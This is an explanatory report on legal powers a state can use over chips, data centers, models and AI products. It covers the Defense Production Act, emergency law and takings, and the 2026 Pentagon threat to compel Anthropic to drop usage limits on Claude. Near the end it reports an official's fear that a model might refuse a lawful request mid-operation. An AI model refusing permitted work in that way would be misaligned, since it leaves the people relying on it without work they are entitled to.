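# State powers to commandeer compute, models and AI deployment in emergencies

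## The AI stack and the kinds of power a state can use on it

Governments have long held legal powers over private industry for use in war, disaster and economic crisis. They can seize a factory, tell its managers whose orders to fill first, forbid a sale, or buy the firm. Governments now regard AI as vital to their security, and private companies own most of the industry. Some governments have therefore begun to use these powers on AI companies, and lawyers disagree about how far the powers reach. To commandeer here means to take over private property by law or to force its owner to work on the state's terms. How much a state can commandeer depends on which part of the industry it targets and which legal power it has over that part.

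### The layers of the stack

The "AI stack" is the set of layers needed to make and use AI. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), a White House executive order to help US companies sell complete AI systems abroad, lists five: hardware (including chips, servers, cloud services and networking), data pipelines and labeling, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. For questions of state power, it is more useful to divide the stack into four layers: chips, data centers and cloud services, models, and the products through which people use them. Chips and cloud services come from different companies, often in different countries, and a law that covers one may miss the other. Data and security measures matter here mostly as parts of the models and data centers they serve.

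Nvidia, a US company, designs the chips on which many developers train their models. A state that controls the supply of chips can influence who builds up large amounts of compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI. This power takes effect slowly, because chips already installed in foreign data centers keep working after sales stop. But it is strong, because very few companies can make advanced chips and a new factory takes years to build. Analysts call a layer with so few suppliers a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut others off.

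Data centers hold the existing compute, and cloud companies such as Amazon rent it out. A state that controls data centers could reserve capacity for its own work, push a company's training run off the machines, or cut off a foreign customer within hours. The buildings cannot be moved abroad, so the local government can always exercise power over them. Another country's government may also have power over them if their owner is headquartered there.

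The model layer consists of developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The valuable object at this layer is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A state with this file and enough compute could run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to remove the developer's restrictions. Unlike a mill, the file can be copied, so the state can take it while the owner keeps the original. The file becomes outdated quickly. A state that also wants the next model needs the developer's staff, and a power to take property does not give it their labor.

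Products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are the layer most people see. A state that controls them can decide who may use AI, for what purposes, and what answers it may give, and may also gain access to records of what users ask. This control affects many people but gives the state little power over the underlying model. A government that blocks a chatbot at home, for example, leaves the model running everywhere else.

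### Five kinds of power

The legal tools fall into five groups, which differ mainly in what they leave to the company.

| Power | Example | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Taking property | In 1952 President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take possession of most US steel mills. | Title, and usually a claim to payment |
| Directing production | Under the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, the government can place an order that a company must fill ahead of its other orders. | Its property and its payment, but not its choice of whom to serve first |
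| Forbidding a transaction or service | In June 2026 a US export order took two AI models offline. | Its property, without the use or the customers that the state has barred |
| Attaching conditions to purchases | A defense ministry can refuse to buy a model unless the contract permits every lawful use of it. | The right to turn the contract down |
| Owning the company | In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. | Its separate legal existence, with the state as a shareholder |

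Some of these tools suit some layers better than others. Taking property, which many legal systems call requisition, works well on data centers because the state can use the machines as soon as it has access and operators. It works less well on a model that its developer must keep updating, so an order to supply the service gives the state more in that case. A ban doesn't require the government to run anything and seldom requires it to pay, but it only denies a capability to others and does not give it to the state. Conditions on purchases need no power of compulsion, but they work only to the extent that the company wants the contract. State ownership can also be a way to support companies. The White House order lists equity investments, along with loans and guarantees, among the federal tools for supporting AI exports.

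### What an emergency is in law

Many of the strongest powers over property and trade are standby powers, which officials may use only in an emergency. In the United States, an emergency is a legal status that the president creates by declaring it. The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so nearly all such powers come from statutes. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs the widest group of them.

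Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because earlier emergencies had not ended. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began to study what would happen if the emergency Truman had proclaimed in 1950, during the Korean War, ended. It was the only emergency then known to be active, but the committee discovered that four were in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

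Under the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, standby powers take effect only when the president specifically declares a national emergency. The president must also name the provisions of law under which officials will act, either in the declaration or in a published executive order. A declaration therefore makes available only the powers in particular statutes, each with its own wording, rather than a general power to do whatever seems necessary. Elizabeth Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 such provisions, including powers to take over or shut down communications facilities, freeze assets and control domestic transportation.

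How much the choice of statute limits a president is debatable. Ben Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, notes that nearly 100 of the provisions require nothing beyond the declaration itself. One is a waiver in the Defense Production Act that lifts limits on the president's power to direct investment in domestic industry. President Trump made it available through the energy emergency he declared in January 2025. Courts often treat whether an emergency really exists as a political question that they should not decide, but they are more willing to rule on whether an official exceeded the statute.

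An emergency can end when the president proclaims its end, when Congress enacts a joint resolution, or on its anniversary if the president has not published a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days. Penalties already incurred and cases already under way survive the end of the emergency, so a company that broke an emergency order while it was in force could still be penalized.

In practice, presidents renew national emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* has 91 entries up to June 2026, and the oldest, which President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, was renewed again in November 2025. The Act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. Congress has treated this as optional, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of any such meeting between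 1980 and 2005.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional, and in 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding that veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies by February 2025, and one had become law, ending the Covid-19 emergency in 2023.

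Goitein, who criticizes how presidents have used the Act, accepts the case for having such powers, because a crisis can come without warning and a large deliberative body may be too slow to respond. She objects when presidents declare emergencies to get around Congress on a policy dispute. In practice, the need for a declaration gives an AI company little protection, and it is more useful to ask which statute the government has named and what its words permit.

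Governments can use several powers over AI without declaring an emergency, including priority orders under the Defense Production Act, conditions on government purchases, and the purchase of shares. Export controls have sometimes relied on emergency declarations. Presidents declared six emergencies between 1983 and 2001 under the title "Continuation of Export Control Regulations" to keep the rules in force while the export statute had lapsed. Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018, and most licensing of advanced chips is now done under that law.

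### Constitutional limits in the United States

Any dispute over a seizure by the US government starts with the steel case of 1952. That April, with a nationwide strike hours away, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running for the Korean War. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

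Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court (text at FindLaw) held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and the government did not rely on one. The Defense Production Act did contain a seizure procedure, but the government's lawyers called it too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. The president's role as commander in chief also did not include a power to take private property to stop a strike. Black wrote that this was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities." He did not doubt that Congress could authorize taking private property for public use.

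Later courts have relied more on a concurring opinion in the same case. Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, argued that presidential power rises and falls with the position of Congress, and he sorted the possibilities into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Power is then at its maximum, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
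2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president then acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", and courts should look at the claim with caution.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had already provided ways to take industrial property, including seizing a plant that refused compulsory government orders and condemning facilities the government needed, and Truman had used none of them. By contrast, Jackson wrote, a seizure under an act of Congress would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions". If a president ever seized a data center, much of the case would depend on whether Congress had authorized the seizure and whether officials had followed the procedure it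 set.

Besides needing legal authority to seize private property, the US government must pay just compensation when it takes that property for public use, under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment. This also applies to temporary seizures. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a coal mine when it seized it, and that compensation for a temporary possession is ordinarily the reasonable value of the property's use. Payment does not make up for missing authority, however. In the steel case, the government argued that the companies could claim full compensation later if the seizure proved unlawful, but Black answered that earlier cases cast doubt on their right to recover it.

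Compensation is harder to set for a model than for a data center. A data center has a rental market, so a court can find the value of its use. If the state takes a copy of a model's weights and the developer keeps selling access to the original, it is much less clear what the developer has lost, and the answer might depend on whether the state's copy leaks or competes with the original. Owners are less likely to be compensated for a ban, because courts are much more reluctant to find a taking when the government restricts property without occupying or acquiring it.

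The major questions doctrine concerns how judges interpret statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine* (2022) explains that the Supreme Court has rejected agencies' claims of authority over issues of vast economic and political significance when Congress has not clearly granted the power. In 2021 the Court used this reasoning to block a federal moratorium on evictions that health officials had based on a general power to stop the spread of disease. Ritter's *Elephants in Mouseholes* (2024) notes that a majority formally embraced the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Court has never said exactly what makes a question "major".

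The major questions doctrine matters for AI because some of the statutes a government might use are decades old, broadly worded and not written with the AI industry in mind. Its present strength is uncertain. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency statute. Six justices agreed on the result, but only three relied on the doctrine, writing that it has no exception for emergency laws. The other three relied on an ordinary reading of the text. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) calls the doctrine "more tenuous" after the ruling. That may understate its strength in domestic disputes, because the three dissenters in the tariff case had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, which did not involve foreign trade.

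## The US Defense Production Act and computing capacity

Two administrations have turned to the Defense Production Act in their dealings with AI developers. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that the government could get steel, machinery and weapons ahead of civilian buyers. Congress has amended it many times since, and it now covers services as well as goods.

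### What remains of the 1950 Act

The original Act had seven titles: priorities and allocations, requisition, financing for new production, price and wage controls, labor disputes, credit controls, and general provisions. Most of the economic controls ended in 1953. In 2009 Congress formally repealed Titles II, IV, V and VI, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, leaving Titles I, III and VII.

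Title II let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials when the defense need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of getting them on fair terms. The government had to pay just compensation. Congress let Title II lapse at the end of June 1953, so officials cannot use the Act today to seize a data center or take a copy of model weights as government property. They can only make the owner do business with them, while the owner keeps title and continues to run the machines. The loss of Title II may matter little for cloud computing, since the government would need the company's operators anyway, but it matters more for model weights, which a state could run without the developer.

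Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand production of critical goods. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. In October 2026 the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million in funding under the Act for oil refineries. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties now use the Act to subsidize favored industries by defining national defense ever more broadly. Title III could also fund chip plants or data centers, but only if the companies agree to take the money.

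Title VII contains the definitions and several powers. One lets the president obtain information from any person if it is needed to enforce or administer the Act, with a fine of up to $10,000 for refusing. The Commerce Department has long used this power to survey defense suppliers. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which Newsroom America lists under the Act.

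Title VII also lets competing companies make voluntary agreements with government approval, which gives them a defense against antitrust claims. The president must first find that conditions may threaten national defense. President Trump made a finding in those words in a June 11, 2026 memorandum to his defense secretary, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. AI developers could in principle use such an agreement to pool compute or share security information.

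### Priority, compelled contracts and allocation

Most of the Act's compulsory force comes from one sentence in Title I, 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a) (*Priority in contracts and orders*), which gives the president three powers.

The priority power lets the President require a company to perform contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before all others. A company that already sells to the government must then fill the government's order first.

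The compelled-contract power lets the president make the priority effective by requiring anyone he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it, even a company that would rather not sell. Both powers exempt employment contracts, so the government can make a cloud company supply computing time, but it cannot use this section to make a particular engineer work there.

The allocation power is wider than the power to prioritize orders. The president can allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever manner, on the conditions and to the extent he thinks national defense requires. A priority order moves one buyer up the queue, whereas an allocation lets the government decide who gets the supply even when it is not buying any. Commerce Department rules divide allocations into orders to reserve capacity for later government orders, orders to take or stop a particular action, and limits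 on how much of something a given program may use. The rules treat allocation as a fallback for when priority orders would not produce enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy.

The allocation clause covered materials and facilities until 1991, when Congress added "services." To allocate cloud computing under the old wording, the government would have had to argue that it was allocating the buildings and machines.

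Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegates these presidential powers to several departments according to the type of good. Separate departments handle energy, health supplies, food and civil transport, and Commerce handles most other things, which would include computing. Commerce lets the Pentagon place rated orders, which are contracts that carry a legal priority rating.

Priority orders are rated either DO or DX. According to a guide for contractors from the National Defense Industrial Association, companies must schedule a DO order ahead of unrated commercial orders where necessary to meet the delivery date, and a DX order ahead of both. The Pentagon rates the vast majority of its contracts DO and reserves DX for a very few programs. Priority orders are therefore routine, and most cause no conflict because suppliers have enough capacity to fill all their orders.

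### When the government must find scarcity

Subsection (b) of § 4511 is the main limit in the text. It prevents the president from using Title I "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

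The Act requires these findings only when the government sets out to control how a material is distributed among civilian buyers, so an ordinary rated order for the military's own use does not need them. Summaries of the Act, including the Congressional Research Service's 2026 report, often describe the requirement more broadly, as a condition for every use of Title I.

The history supports the narrower reading. Congress added subsection (b) in 1952 and rewrote it in 1953. According to the code's note on the 1953 change, Congress kept the powers for defense production and generally ended them for the civilian market, except in cases of shortage. In 2009, Congress directed agencies to write rules for using Title I "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions." When President Trump wanted to control civilian distribution of medical goods in March 2020, he made the subsection (b) findings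 expressly for protective equipment and ventilators.

Subsection (b) also requires a scarcity finding only for controlling the civilian distribution of a "material", while subsection (a) covers materials, services and facilities. Chips are plainly materials, but rented computing time looks more like a service, so the government could argue that it may ration cloud capacity among civilian customers without a scarcity finding. A company would answer that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, and that renting time on a chip is a way of using the chip. The 2020 order gives this reading some support, because it referred to controlling materials "including applicable services" in the civilian market.

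### Refusing an order, and the penalties

Commerce Department rules at 15 C.F.R. § 700.13 govern when a company may or must reject a rated order. A company must reject a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can, but conflicts with unrated orders do not justify a rejection. It may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, if it does not supply the item or perform the service, or if it provides the item or service only for its own use and has filled no outside orders for it in the past two years. The company normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and must give its reasons for any rejection in writing.

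An AI developer can argue that its usage policy is one of its regular terms of sale, which bears directly on the government's 2026 threat to compel Anthropic to supply its model. The own-use ground could protect a developer that trains models on a private cluster it has never rented out. It protects a cloud company much less, because a company that has sold some of a service must accept rated orders up to the amount it has sold.

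Anyone who willfully breaks a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large technology company, although the prospect of prison may weigh on its managers. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which is probably the stronger threat because a company that ignores it risks contempt of court.

### A worked example: 90 days of GPU time

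Suppose a cloud company rents out 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and the Pentagon wants 30% of their time for 90 days to run military models. The GPUs supply 216 million GPU-hours over that period, so the Pentagon's share is 64.8 million, or 720,000 a day. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the Pentagon would pay $162 million.

The simplest route is a DO-rated contract for that number of hours, delivered evenly over 90 days. It relies on the priority power and, if the company does not want to sell, on the compelled-contract power. The Pentagon would need a written determination that the program supports national defense, which is easy to make for military work. It would not need the scarcity findings in subsection (b), because it is buying for itself. An order to hold back 30% of the company's capacity for buyers to be named later would be an allocation. If Commerce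 told every large cloud company how to divide its capacity among banks, hospitals and AI developers, those companies could reasonably insist on the subsection (b) findings.

To fill the Pentagon's order, the company would probably start with idle machines, then take capacity from unrated customers, first those on cheap contracts that let it interrupt their work and then those with reserved capacity. An AI developer halfway through a training run might have to finish on fewer chips, or wait. Customers with earlier DO-rated orders would keep their place unless the Pentagon's order had a DX rating, which would take priority over theirs.

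The Pentagon pays for the computing time, and the company may not charge more than it does for comparable unrated work. Displaced customers have little recourse. The Act protects a company from damages for acts that result from obeying an order. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied that protection to an aircraft maker that delivered airliners late because it put military orders first during the Vietnam War, even though officials had often made their requests informally. The government is also unlikely to owe the customers anything. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a buyer whose steel contract became worthless when the government took the mill's whole output. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel, not the contract.

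During the Vietnam War, the government used the Defense Production Act to require chemical companies to make the herbicide Agent Orange. Veterans later sued the manufacturers, which settled and asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against the manufacturers, holding that the Act's protection from liability did not oblige the government to repay a company that had settled. A company compelled to supply computing or a model for military use could likewise have to bear the cost of settling claims if that use caused serious harm.

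The company can reject the order on the grounds in § 700.13, for example because the Pentagon will not accept its normal payment terms. It can also show that it cannot deliver 720,000 GPU-hours a day by the stated date and offer a later one. It can ask Commerce for relief from exceptional hardship, but it must keep complying while it waits for an answer. A court would probably reject an argument that the Pentagon does not need the capacity, because the statute leaves necessity to the president's judgment. The company would have a better chance arguing that officials had exceeded the statute by serving a purpose unrelated to national defense or by rationing the civilian market without the required findings.

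### How governments have used the powers

The closest precedent for rationing compute is the Controlled Materials Plan of the Korean War. From July 1951 the National Production Authority, part of the Commerce Department, used it to divide the country's steel, copper and aluminum. Each federal agency with a claim on the metals estimated its needs for the coming quarter. Officials compared the total with the expected supply and gave every agency an allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among their contractors, who passed shares down to their own suppliers.

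A plan of this kind could work for GPU-hours in some respects, because there are few large suppliers and the unit is easy to count. But an hour on an old chip is worth much less than an hour on a new one, and nobody can stockpile unused hours. Planners would also need to know who was using the machines and for what, which cloud companies may not know.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used all three titles of the Act. President Trump's order of March 18, 2020 gave the health secretary the priority and allocation powers over medical supplies, and a later order added Title III finance and voluntary agreements. At the end of March, Trump ordered the use of the power to compel contracts against General Motors to obtain ventilators, although the company had already announced plans to help make them. The government also gave priority ratings to vaccine contracts, and in 2021 Congress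 appropriated $10 billion to use the Act against the pandemic.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency allocated scarce medical goods under the Act, sometimes in new ways. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency admitted it may have lacked enough trained staff to manage these powers, which may have added to confusion among other agencies. Officials rationing compute would probably face the same problem, and they would need technical staff whom AI companies also want to hire.

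The first use of the Act against AI developers relied on its power to collect information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The reports had to cover the companies' training activities, how they protected the training process and the model weights from theft, who owned the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The interim threshold covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any computing cluster above a set size.

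Commerce began collecting reports in January 2024 and that September proposed a permanent rule requiring them quarterly. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the rule took effect. No court ruled on whether the Act authorized the order. Critics argued that Biden was using a law about military supply to regulate the safety of commercial software. Defenders could reply that the government cannot plan its use of an industry without knowing what the industry can make, and that models with military uses belong to the industrial base. This reply is fairly strong for the reports on computing clusters, which closely resemble older factory surveys. It is weaker for test results if officials wanted them mainly to judge whether a product was safe for the public.

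### How far the text reaches

In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argued that the Act could help the government both encourage and govern AI development if Congress updated it and officials used it fully. He was writing before any president had applied the Act to AI developers, and he wanted the debate to happen early because it would shape what companies expected of the government's powers and show where Congress had left gaps. Since Baker thinks the Act reaches AI but needs updating, his view gives little support to officials who would use the present text in a new way during a crisis.

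The Act's definitions support a broad reading of its powers. National defense covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, the protection of critical infrastructure, and directly related activities. Services include any effort needed to develop, produce or use a critical technology, and the president can designate a technology as critical. An order for computing time to run military models easily falls within these definitions. Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, that the Act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control" by the government.

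The argument against reading the Act very broadly is that Congress has narrowed it since 1950, letting the requisition power lapse and cutting back control of the civilian market. Judges could take both decisions as signs that Congress did not mean Title I to become a general power over the economy. The major questions doctrine would give them another reason to require clear wording before accepting a novel use. Courts would probably distinguish between orders to buy what a company already sells and orders that change what it sells. A cloud company that rents GPUs by the hour would have a weaker objection under that distinction, because the government would be asking for more of its ordinary product.

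### The expiry date and the proposed reform

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has reauthorized it at least 53 times since 1950, and let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, extended it to December 11, 2026. The text of the change, section 2004, appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1. The Senate passed the measure 90–6 and the House 370–48, and the president signed it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

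Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on December 3 Congress was still negotiating a year-end package that would join another stopgap to the annual defense policy bill. If Congress does not extend the Act, the government will lose the priority, compelled-contract and allocation powers after December 11, with some exceptions. A 1975 law keeps the separate power over energy supplies in § 4511(c) in force even if the rest expires. The military could also fall back on section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations lists among the legal bases for the priority rules. Section 18 lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take possession of a plant that refuses to fill them. But it covers "articles or materials", so it fits chips much better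 than cloud services.

The main reform proposal is the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0. wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* dates the vote to March 4 and the formal report to the House to April 15. In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, proposed adding it to the annual defense bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

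For AI companies, the most important change in H.R. 7688 is to Title I. The president could use the priority power only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster, or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this could restrict the executive. It is unclear by how much, because officials could probably connect computing to one of the many national emergencies already in force, or the president could declare a new one. Companies may benefit more from the requirement that an order address the emergency, because a judge could test whether it does. Limiting the power to emergencies could also cause problems for the Pentagon, which puts priority ratings on most of its contracts in ordinary times.

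The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000 and add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI, semiconductors and other fields affect activities essential to national defense.

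## The 2026 threat to compel Anthropic to supply its model

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already relied on. He wanted the company to supply Claude without two restrictions on its use. The government dropped the threat within days and issued no order, so the courts never had to decide whether the Act allowed one.

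### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the basic facts, which are undisputed. The order came in a lawsuit Anthropic brought over the government's later actions. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

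In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Hegseth then made the Pentagon's position a general rule. In a January 9 memorandum from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) (2026), he wrote that the military must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful operations. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted the newest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and he considered moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully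 behave as intended.

Pentagon officials denied that the dispute was about weapons or surveillance. According to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026), they said that all of the military's uses would be lawful and that private companies cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, criticize the government's methods but accept that this argument has substance, because the military answers to Congress, the courts and the chain of command, not to software vendors.

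Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also worried that the model might be unavailable during an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. In early January, after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defense contractor, whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael said on a podcast that it made him fear a refusal or an outage during the next operation (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to any use of its model in the Maduro operation.

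In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a separate reason for each restriction. On weapons, he wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, although such weapons may one day prove critical to defense. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. If he was right, an any-lawful-use clause would permit the surveillance that concerned him.

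### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until about 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier on security grounds. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

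Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, described these as alternatives. But in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, a senior Pentagon official said the government would do both. Michigan Public (2026) quoted a senior official as saying the military would use Anthropic's tools "if they want to or not".

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He offered to keep Claude available for as long as the military needed it while it moved to another provider. The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell warned that if Anthropic did not agree, the Pentagon would end the partnership and designate the company a supply chain risk. His warning, quoted in a news story that Stealth Edit Watch archived, did not list compulsion among the consequences. But around midday on February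 27, Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) still described the Act as central to the dispute.

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar agencies. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation soon after the deadline passed. Neither man mentioned the Defense Production Act or explained why the government had not used it.

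Their posts still contained some compulsion. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth declared that the company would continue its services for up to six months. Neither cited a law requiring this, and Amodei's offer meant they did not need one. The offer may also help explain why the threat to compel supply disappeared, since it let the Pentagon keep Claude running while it changed suppliers, without defending a novel order in court.

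### Faster access to the existing model

The legality of an order would have depended on what it required. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the meeting, distinguishes a demand for Claude without its contractual limits from a demand that Anthropic retrain it. It treats priority access to the existing product as settled law.

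An order to supply Claude would need only a priority-rated contract under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could not claim that it did not supply the service, since it already sold Claude to the government. President Biden's use of the Act to collect reports from AI developers also makes it harder to argue that the law does not cover AI at all.

The Pentagon already had access to Claude. The priority power would have put its requests ahead of others but left the usage policy, the only thing in dispute, in place.

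### The same model without the usage policy

The undisputed account of the February 24 meeting suggests that Hegseth wanted this. The legal question is whether the usage policy is a term of sale or part of the product.

The government's best argument is that it was asking for the same product on new terms. The model weights would be identical, and Anthropic would not have to build anything. Anthropic's evidence in the later lawsuit supports this argument, because the company said it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on military systems. Anthropic had also relaxed its terms for the military before, which makes it harder to argue that any one clause is essential to the product. The government could then rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses. One condition could be that the military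 may use the service for any lawful purpose. The government would not need a scarcity finding for the military's own use.

Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon wanted a product the company did not sell. Even the military's version of the policy had always contained the two restrictions. Anthropic had never trained or tested Claude for autonomous warfare, so by licensing it for that use, the company would promise something it did not believe the model could do. Similarly, a pill sold for one disease is a different commercial product when sold for another, even if the chemistry is the same. If Claude without the restrictions is a different product, the Commerce Department rules on terms of sale and items not supplied would let Anthropic reject a rated order. Anthropic could also argue that the "conditions" in the allocation clause cover only who receives a service and how much, and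 do not let the president rewrite the supplier's contract.

The usage policy also limits Anthropic's exposure to legal claims. If a model it was compelled to supply helped to kill the wrong people, the company might have to settle claims at its own expense, as the makers of Agent Orange did.

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government, though he cites Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side has "a slam dunk". The rule on terms of sale is weak protection because the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. But James Baker, the former military appeals judge, found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

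Hegseth could place a rated order himself, but his stronger case needed the president or the Commerce Secretary, because Commerce would handle an allocation and controls exceptions to the rules on rejecting orders. A formal DO-rated order would normally have given Anthropic 15 working days to accept or reject it, compared with the three days in his ultimatum.

If the government had issued an order, Bullock expected that Anthropic would have complied under protest, because willful refusal is a crime, and immediately asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days.

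### A retrained model

Removing the usage policy would not have addressed Michael's fear that Claude might refuse a request in the middle of an operation, because such a refusal comes from the model's training, which a new contract would not change. At least one account suggested that the Pentagon wanted more than new contract terms. Powered by AI's *Anthropic won't budge as Pentagon escalates AI dispute* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the government would force the company to "tailor a version of the model" to military needs.

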